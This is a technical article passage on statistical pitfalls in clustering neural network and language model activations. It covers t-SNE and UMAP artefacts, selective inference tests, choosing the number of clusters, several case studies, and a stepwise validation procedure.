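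The same property makes weak groups look strong. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved that a map with two perfectly separated clusters can come from data in which the same clusters have a silhouette score arbitrarily close to zero. They also made a version of a real 2,638-cell dataset in which the clusters were much weaker, and t-SNE drew it the same way as the original. UMAP moved the clusters around but still showed them clearly. When all distances are nearly equal, tiny differences in the data can completely change the map. Changing the squared distances between 200 equidistant points by at most 1% produced very different t-SNE maps.

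### Splitting and merging on the map

A map can also turn a continuum into groups. Suppose 10,000 points lie uniformly at random along a line, and we link each point to its five nearest neighbours. A somewhat wide gap between two adjacent points breaks the graph if the points on each side all have their five nearest neighbours on that side. On average, this happens at about 90 places, so the graph splits into about 90 pieces, which a mapping method can draw apart. If we link each point to 15 neighbours instead, the chance of even one break is only about 2%.

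Maps can also hide clusters that exist. At most three points can be equally far apart in a plane, compared with 769 in 768 dimensions. When many groups are equally far apart, the map must place some closer together than others, and *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) warns that distinct groups may overlap as a result. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021) presents several datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE failed to show at any perplexity.

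Hubs can cause the same failure. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the groups. Adding a single point at the overall mean destroyed the separation, because that point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others. UMAP was less sensitive to one such point, but several could change the shape of its clusters considerably. In a test on embeddings of 2,225 news articles, adding 220 such points halved the silhouette score of the five topics on the t-SNE map. These points were chosen to do damage, so the test doesn't show how much hubs usually distort a map.

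Distant outliers have almost the opposite effect. Adding 1,100 of them to the news articles did not disturb the topics, because t-SNE absorbed the outliers into the existing clusters, where HDBSCAN can no longer label them as noise. The study of automotive requirements also assigns every point that HDBSCAN leaves out to the nearest cluster, which removes the remaining noise labels.

### A test on network activations

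Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025) compared HDBSCAN with and without UMAP on activations from a neural network that decodes radio signals (*Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*). They simulated the signals, so they knew the physical properties of every input, including the signal-to-noise ratio. They extended the method that Bäuerle and colleagues used for image models by summarising each unit's values with an estimated distribution.

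The table gives the number of clusters in one early layer. The UMAP columns differ only in the number of dimensions of the map.

| Minimum cluster size | No UMAP | UMAP, 5 dimensions | UMAP, 10 dimensions | UMAP, 15 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2,430 | 2,410 | 2,427 |
| 5 | 8 | 1,014 | 945 | 1,062 |
| 9 | 6 | 2 | 371 | 329 |
| 15 | 2 | 2 | 146 | 178 |
| 19 | 2 | 133 | 90 | 2 |

With a minimum cluster size of 19, Tuononen and colleagues found 133 clusters in five UMAP dimensions and 2 in fifteen. Without UMAP, and with a minimum size of 5, one cluster contained 33,063 of the 40,000 inputs and the other seven had at most 14 each. The researchers concluded that the activations had no strong group structure but varied continuously with the signal-to-noise ratio. Conventional receivers also adapt gradually as a signal gets noisier.

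In the output layer, HDBSCAN found 139 clusters without UMAP and 1,176 with it. Some of the 139 matched especially noisy or clear signals, but the 1,176 had no recognisable physical meaning. The researchers suspect that UMAP split the continuum into separate pieces.

Leaving out the map does not fully solve the problem, however. HDBSCAN either classified every input as noise or failed to finish when run on the raw activations without summarising or rescaling them. Bäuerle and colleagues' earlier method, run on an image model with the settings they recommended, left 73–95% of the images outside any cluster. These tests used convolutional networks, and similar experiments on language model activations would show how often the same problems arise there.

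### Settings and surviving neighbourhoods

Changing the settings is a simple way to catch some of these artefacts. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) used UMAP on vectors that describe how parts of a small language model respond to individual tokens, rather than on activations. It warns that a low *n_neighbors* can create misleading clusters, so it varied the setting from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and kept only the patterns that appeared throughout.

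HDBSCAN's own settings also matter. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) ran it 11,760 times on text embeddings for 12 topics. The settings strongly affected the number of clusters, but for ten of the topics it always found more than two. The claim that there are more than two clusters is therefore much more stable than any exact count, though a method can also give a wrong result consistently.

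The best defence of these maps is that they may preserve neighbourhoods even when they distort everything else. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) proved in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* that the early phase of t-SNE recovers groups that are sufficiently well separated. In the examples with artificially weakened clusters, Bergam and colleagues changed all the distances but not their order, so each point kept the same nearest neighbours and the clusters on the map exaggerated a real pattern. The UMAP plots of the radio network also showed inputs in order of signal-to-noise ratio, although clustering the maps often split that order into hundreds of pieces.

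No map to a fixed number of dimensions can preserve the neighbourhoods of every dataset, so researchers have to check each map, for example by computing what share of each point's nearest neighbours in the original space are still among its nearest neighbours on the map. A high share supports using the map to explore which inputs are similar, but researchers still need to check gaps on the map against the original distances. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), which also uses UMAP for about 780,000 vectors from a language model, scores its clusters on a graph of distances between the original vectors. The score compares the links that leave a cluster with those inside it, so a gap that exists only on the map cannot improve the score.

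## Testing whether the clusters are real

If 1,000 points from a single Gaussian with standard deviation 1 are split at the middle, the means of the two halves are 1.6 apart. Each half has a standard deviation of only 0.60, so an ordinary t-test for a difference in means gives a t of about 42, even though the data contain no groups. Anything above 2 normally counts as significant. The t-test assumes that the points were assigned to groups without looking at their values, but this split put all the low values in one half and all the high values in the other.

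The halves look even more distinct in high dimensions. In 768 dimensions, 1,000 points from a round Gaussian will by chance have a direction in which their variance is about 3.5 instead of 1. If the points are split in half along that direction, the means of the halves differ by 3.0.

Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem. If we label 500 new points by which side of the cut they fall on, t is still about 30. New points help only if the test uses a measurement that wasn't used to label them.

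In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) measured how this double dipping affects ordinary 90% confidence intervals for the difference between two clusters. The intervals contained the true difference in 37% of simulated datasets without any groups, 86% with moderately separated groups and 91% with well-separated ones. Ordinary intervals are therefore least reliable when it is unclear whether there are any groups.

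### A test that allows for the clustering

Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, developed a test that takes the clustering into account. It compares the distance between two centroids only with the distances in datasets on which the algorithm would have returned the same two clusters. It has three steps:

1. Slide the two clusters together or apart along the line through their centroids, leaving their shapes and all other points unchanged.
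2. Find the set S of distances at which the algorithm still returns these two clusters.
3. Calculate p = P(φ ≥ observed distance, given that φ is in S), where φ is the distance that two groups with equal true means would have if someone had fixed the groups in advance.

The two halves of the Gaussian touch, so suppose they can move only 0.002 closer before a point changes clusters. Then p is the chance of a distance above 1.596 divided by the chance of one above 1.594. Both chances are around 10⁻¹⁴⁰, but their ratio is 0.45, so the test gives no evidence of a difference. If a gap between the halves let them move 0.02 closer, p would be 0.0003.

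Gao and colleagues tried the test on gene activity measurements from 600 immune cells of one type. Ward's method split the cells into three clusters, and an ordinary test gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for every pair of clusters. The corrected p-values were 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. With 200 cells from each of three types, the corrected p-values were all below 10⁻²⁷.

The correction can also miss real differences. In data on the bills and flippers of 107 penguins, the corrected test correctly found no difference between two clusters of the same species (p = 0.59, against 0.004 for the ordinary test). But it gave p-values of 0.07, 0.29 and 0.71 for three pairs of clusters from different species, which looked clearly distinct on a plot. Moving the clusters in these pairs only slightly closer together would have changed the algorithm's result.

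*Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) extended the test to k-means by considering only datasets on which every round of Lloyd's algorithm gives the same assignments as on the observed data. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) describes a related method that tests one coordinate at a time.

These tests assume that the points are independent and that the noise is Gaussian, with a known covariance that is the same for every point. Activations violate the first assumption because tokens from the same text influence one another. *Post-clustering Inference under Dependence* (2023) shows that ignoring such dependence makes the p-values invalid. Massive activations violate the second assumption because they are far from Gaussian.

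The covariance is a problem because it describes the noise within groups, and nobody knows the groups beforehand. An estimate from the whole dataset includes the differences between groups, so it is too large and makes real groups harder to detect. Chen and Gao avoid the estimate in *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (2026) by testing a stricter hypothesis, that all points in the two clusters have the same true mean. In their simulations, an ordinary test wrongly rejected equal means in 85–100% of cases, while theirs kept to the intended error rate. However, their method needs more points in the two clusters than there are dimensions, so it would not work for two average clusters from the BERT study by Dalvi and colleagues, which together have about 420 tokens in 768 dimensions.

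Another approach splits each point instead of the sample. If x is an activation and g is artificial noise with the same covariance as the real noise, then x + g and x − g are independent. A researcher can find clusters in the x + g values and test them on the x − g values. This also requires knowing the noise covariance, and Chen and Gao cite a proof that a single Gaussian observation cannot be split into independent parts without it.

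Even a valid rejection does not show that the groups are separate, because the null hypothesis is that two clusters have equal means, which is also false for two halves of a continuum. Suppose 1,000 true values lie evenly along a line ten times as long as the standard deviation of the noise. If we know the noise level, the test for the two halves has a median p-value of about 0.0002, although there is no gap between them. If we estimate the noise level from the total spread, the median p-value is about 0.4. The result therefore depends on what the researcher counts as noise. *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) points out that testing two particular clusters is also fundamentally different from testing whether the data have any cluster structure at all.

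Testing every pair of clusters can also produce many false positives when there are many clusters. A thousand clusters form 499,500 pairs, so even a valid test at the 5% level could produce about 25,000. A better approach is to test only neighbouring clusters and correct for the number of tests.

### Choosing the number of clusters

Researchers often support a clustering by showing that some value of k, the number of clusters, stands out. But the three usual methods for choosing k can all favor a particular value even when the data has no groups.

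The elbow method plots the k-means objective J against k and looks for a bend, after which adding clusters reduces J only slightly. For points spread evenly along a line, two, three and four clusters explain 75%, 89% and 94% of the variance. The curve seems to bend at two or three even though the points form no clusters, because J is proportional to 1/k².

The silhouette of a point is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the other points in its cluster and b is its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. Many analysts treat an average silhouette above 0.5 as a sign of reasonable structure. But points spread evenly along a line average 0.63 when the line is cut in half, while the two well-separated groups in 768 dimensions from the previous section scored about 0.008. The silhouette is also undefined for k = 1, so choosing the k with the highest silhouette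 can never give a single cluster.

The gap statistic can return k = 1, meaning that it found no separate groups. It compares the log of the clustering error J with its average on reference data spread evenly through a box around the real data, and looks for a k at which the real error is unusually low. This works if ungrouped data would fill the box. Points spread evenly around a circle have no groups, but their error falls roughly as 1/k², while the error for reference points filling a square falls as 1/k. The gap therefore keeps growing at large k, and a researcher who picks the k with the largest gap may end up with the largest value they tried.

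### Stability, labels and names

**Agreement between runs** measures how precisely the data and the algorithm determine a partition. Low agreement is good evidence that the boundaries are arbitrary, but high agreement is much weaker evidence of groups. If we split each of two samples of 1,000 points from the same one-dimensional Gaussian into two clusters, then label new points using each result, the two labellings have an adjusted Rand index of about 0.9. They agree because both runs cut near the middle, which is the best place to cut a Gaussian.

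When Abrahao sorted token averages into ten categories, the results from different random starts had an average adjusted Rand index of 0.76. But two divisions of a circle into ten equal arcs, each rotated at random, would average 0.63. Running the same stability analysis on data without groups would give a more informative comparison.

**Agreement with outside labels** shows that the clusters carry information about something independent of the algorithm. Abrahao's categories matched coarse parts of speech with a V-measure of 0.37, where 1 is a perfect match. But clusters can match labels without any gaps between groups. If a model represents temperature along a curve, cutting the curve in half will closely match the labels "hot" and "cold". The labels are also no longer independent if the researcher uses them to choose the layer or k and then reports the agreement on the same data.

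Cluster names need two checks. The first tests whether a name predicts membership. A person or language model names the cluster using half of its members, and a second judge, given only that name, tries to pick out the other half from a list that also includes non-members. This catches names that fit a few typical examples but not the rest of the cluster.

The second check is whether judges can name groups without real boundaries as well as they name clusters. Random groups of tokens are the easiest control, but a randomly chosen token and its 200 nearest neighbours make a stronger one. If similar tokens lie close together, such a group will usually have a theme, even in a continuum. If judges can name these groups as often as clusters, the names show that the space is organised by meaning, not that it divides into clusters.

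**Comparison with an untrained network** shows whether training produced the structure. Even an untrained network responds similarly to similar inputs, so it can form readable clusters of identical words. Abrahao found much less category structure in untrained models than in trained ones, though the size of the difference varied. In OLMo-2, the categories' share of the variance rose from 0.2% before training to 10.8% near the end. In Pythia models, it rose from about 3% to between 5% and 11%. These measurements used categories fitted to the finished model, which favours that model, so clustering each network separately would be a fairer comparison.

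**Interventions** show whether the model uses what the clusters describe. Shafran and colleagues steered a model towards a cluster's theme by moving activations towards the cluster's centroid, but this would also work if the centroid were one point on a continuum. Testing the boundary between two clusters requires moving activations across it in small steps. If the output changes much faster at the boundary than on either side, the model treats the two sides as different categories, whereas a steady change suggests that they are parts of a continuum.

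### Four mistakes in one analysis

Abrahao's audit of an earlier version of the study of variance in language models best illustrates how these checks can fail. Abrahao submitted that version but withdrew it before review after finding three false results. A fourth mistake emerged while Abrahao was preparing the new version.

The earlier version reported that categories became 145 times tighter from the smallest to the largest model in a family. Its score divided the variance within categories by the fourth power of the distance between them, so the result depended on the units of the activations. If we multiply every activation by 10, the variance grows by a factor of 100 and the fourth power of the distance by 10,000, so the clusters seem 100 times tighter although their arrangement is unchanged. Abrahao attributes a factor of 64 to the larger model having eight times as many dimensions.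 With a score that has no units, the trend was flat or slightly reversed. The earlier version's control, which used parts of speech in place of clusters and seemed to rule out an artefact of clustering, had the same flaw because it used the same score.

**A pattern that was true by definition.** In neural collapse, any two of K centred class means have a cosine of −1/(K − 1). The earlier version found an average cosine of about −0.10 for ten categories, close to the ideal −0.111, and took this as evidence of collapse. But centred vectors always sum to zero. If all K of them have length 1, the squared length of their sum is

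K + K(K − 1) × (average cosine) = 0

so the average cosine must be −1/(K − 1). For example, four vectors could point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron, or two could point left and two right along a single line. The average cosine is −1/3 in both cases. Random partitions of Abrahao's data did as well as the learned categories or better. The spread of the cosines is more informative, since all six are −1/3 for the tetrahedron, whereas on the line four are −1 and two are 1.

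The earlier version used distances to category centroids to detect documents unlike the reference text. It seemed to work very well, with an AUROC of 0.91–0.97. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unusual document scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5.) But the detector was measuring vocabulary. Only about 500 common tokens had distances, and every other token received the same substitute value. Unusual documents contained more of these other tokens. When Abrahao scored only the tokens that had distances, the AUROC fell to 0.36–0.45, worse than guessing. With all tokens included, changing only the substitute value moved the AUROC anywhere between 0.5 and 0.97.

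**Tightness compared with shuffled labels.** To show that the categories were meaningful, Abrahao measured the variance within clusters relative to the squared distance between them, then shuffled the cluster labels among the tokens and measured it again. By this measure, the real clusters were 20–31 times tighter than the shuffled ones for about 500 common tokens, and 703–865 times tighter for the full vocabulary.

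The halved Gaussian produces an even larger ratio than these. Each half has a variance of 0.363, and the squared distance between the means is 2.55, so the score is 0.14. After shuffling, each group has a variance of about 1, and the squared distance between the means averages only 0.004, so the score is about 250, roughly 1,750 times higher. With 100 points instead of 1,000, the ratio would be only about 175, because the means of small random groups lie farther apart. The ratio therefore grows with the number of points, which probably explains much of the difference between Abrahao's two samples.

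Abrahao then generated Gaussian data with the same covariance as the real token averages but no linguistic content. The clusters that k-means produced in these data were 12–25 times tighter than shuffled ones for the smaller sample and 458–769 times tighter for the full vocabulary. These ratios were 57–92% of those for the real data.

### Why the Gaussian comparison is strict

The excess over this null can be small even when the groups are strong. Real groups increase the variance along the directions that separate them. Gaussian data with the same covariance has the same extra variance, so k-means can split it along those directions too. Abrahao therefore treats the factor of 1.1–1.75 as a lower bound on the learned structure.

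A two-group example shows how strict the comparison can be. Suppose two equal groups with standard deviation 1 lie 4 apart, and 100 other coordinates contain only noise with variance 1. The boundary between the groups puts 98% of the points on the correct side. In Gaussian data with the same covariance, k-means splits the points along the same long direction, and the real clusters are only 1.3 times as tight as the ones it produces. Moving the groups farther apart helps little, because this factor cannot exceed π/2, or about 1.57, as long as most of the variance is in the other coordinates. Abrahao's excess is therefore compatible with quite distinct groups but does not prove that they exist.

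It is easier to distinguish the two cases by looking for a gap between the groups. Along the line between the centroids, the real data have only 27% as many points at the boundary as at the centre of a group, while the Gaussian data are densest at the boundary. This check requires points that were not used to compute the centroids, because in high dimensions each point pulls its own centroid towards itself. If we split 1,000 points at random in 768 dimensions, the two centroids will be about 1.75 standard deviations apart, and the points used to compute them will appear to form two separate groups.

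### What rejecting a null establishes

By contrast, a permutation test in *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) used a much weaker null. Saban clustered test questions and programming tasks by which language models failed them. The main analysis covered 18 models and 1,253 tasks from six benchmarks. Saban represented each task by the models' passes and failures on it, with a small weight given to the meaning of its text. Reducing the data with UMAP and clustering them with HDBSCAN gave 25 clusters with a silhouette of 0.119. A second run gave 23 clusters with a silhouette of 0.140.

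To test the second result, Saban separately shuffled each model's results among the tasks. This keeps each model's overall pass rate but destroys any tendency of models to fail the same tasks. Over 1,000 shuffles, the average silhouette was −0.085, and none reached 0.140. Saban concludes that the models' individual pass rates cannot explain the clusters.

However, the test kept the original cluster labels instead of clustering the shuffled data again. The labels were fitted to the real results, which gave them an advantage that shuffling removed. The halved Gaussian would easily pass the same test, since shuffling its values while keeping the labels turns the halves into random groups. Random labels also tend to give negative silhouettes when there are many clusters, because the score compares a point's distance to the cluster it was randomly assigned with its distance to the nearest of the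 22 others, which is usually smaller.

Saban kept the labels fixed because repeating the clustering 1,000 times would have taken a lot of computation. A basic test needs far fewer repetitions. If the real data score higher than all 19 shuffled datasets that went through the whole pipeline, the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05.

Even if the clustering were rerun after each shuffle, shuffling the columns would test only whether the models' failures depend on one another. Differences in task difficulty are enough to create that dependence. Suppose difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each model fails a task with a probability equal to the task's difficulty. Two models would then both fail a third of the tasks, compared with a quarter if their failures were independent. The null hypothesis of independence would be false, even though the tasks differed only on a continuous scale of difficulty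 and there were no distinct kinds of failure.

Missing data could also create dependence. Twelve of the 18 models had no results for three of the six benchmarks, and Saban filled each gap with the model's average. All tasks from those three benchmarks therefore had the same values for those twelve models, which would make the tasks look alike regardless of the models' abilities. This resembles the substitute value in Abrahao's detector. Shuffling only the observed results while leaving the filled entries in place would show how much of the silhouette score comes from filling the gaps.

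Saban's held-out tests give better evidence that the groups are useful. Saban built the clusters without one model, then predicted which clusters that model would mostly fail on. Predictions based on the results of the most similar other model had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for a majority vote of the models. This shows that similar models fail on similar groups of tasks. It would show that these particular groups matter only if the same prediction worked less well for other groupings, such as difficulty bands.

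Different nulls therefore support different claims:

| Null | What it preserves | What a better score on the real data supports |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the cluster labels | all the data | the labels depend on the data, as they do after any clustering |
| Shuffle each column, cluster again | the values of each coordinate | the coordinates depend on one another |
| Gaussian with the same covariance, cluster again | all variances and correlations | there is structure beyond them, such as groups, curves or extreme values |
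| Smooth curve or scale fitted to the data, cluster again | the continuous explanation | that continuous explanation is not enough |
| Untrained network, cluster again | the inputs and the architecture | training changed the structure |

Matching the covariance is stricter than shuffling columns, but it still doesn't test specifically for groups. Cutting a circle of points in half leaves 59% of the variance within the halves, while cutting a Gaussian with the same covariance leaves 68%. The circle therefore looks more clustered than its Gaussian null, even though it contains no groups. To claim separate groups, a researcher also has to compare the data with the most plausible continuous alternative. For Saban's data, that could be a simulation with one difficulty for each task and one ability for each model.

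### An ordered procedure

The following order puts the cheap checks first, along with those most likely to change the claim.

1. Write down the claim before clustering. "These clusters summarise the activations", "they predict part of speech" and "the model has separate categories" need different evidence.
2. Set aside a third of the data for testing, and divide the data by document. If tokens from one document are on both sides, the test data are not independent.
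3. Check which coordinates dominate the distances and whether any values are missing or substituted. Repeat the clustering without the dominant directions.
4. Cluster the remaining data with several values of k, several random starts and different subsamples. Compare how the results label the same points, and drop any claim about boundaries that move.
5. Generate at least 19 null datasets that match the claim, and put each through the whole pipeline, including preprocessing, any low-dimensional map and the choice of k. For a claim about separate groups, use both a Gaussian with the same covariance and a continuous alternative.
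6. Project the test data onto the line between each pair of neighbouring centroids and look for a region with fewer points. Without one, describe the clusters as parts of a continuum unless other evidence separates them, since very close groups may have no gap.
7. Plant a known group of realistic size in the data and check whether the pipeline finds it.
8. Name the clusters from one part of the data and test the names on another. Give the same judges groups made of random tokens and their nearest neighbours, without telling them which groups are which.
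9. Repeat the analysis on an untrained network with the same architecture, fitting new clusters to its activations.
10. If the claim is that the model uses the categories, change the activations and measure the effect on its output. Compare the change with equally large changes towards neighbouring clusters, since random directions are too easy to beat.

A clustering that fails at step 5 or 6 can still be a good summary or a useful source of hypotheses. The researcher should then report it as such and state how many clusterings they tried before choosing it.
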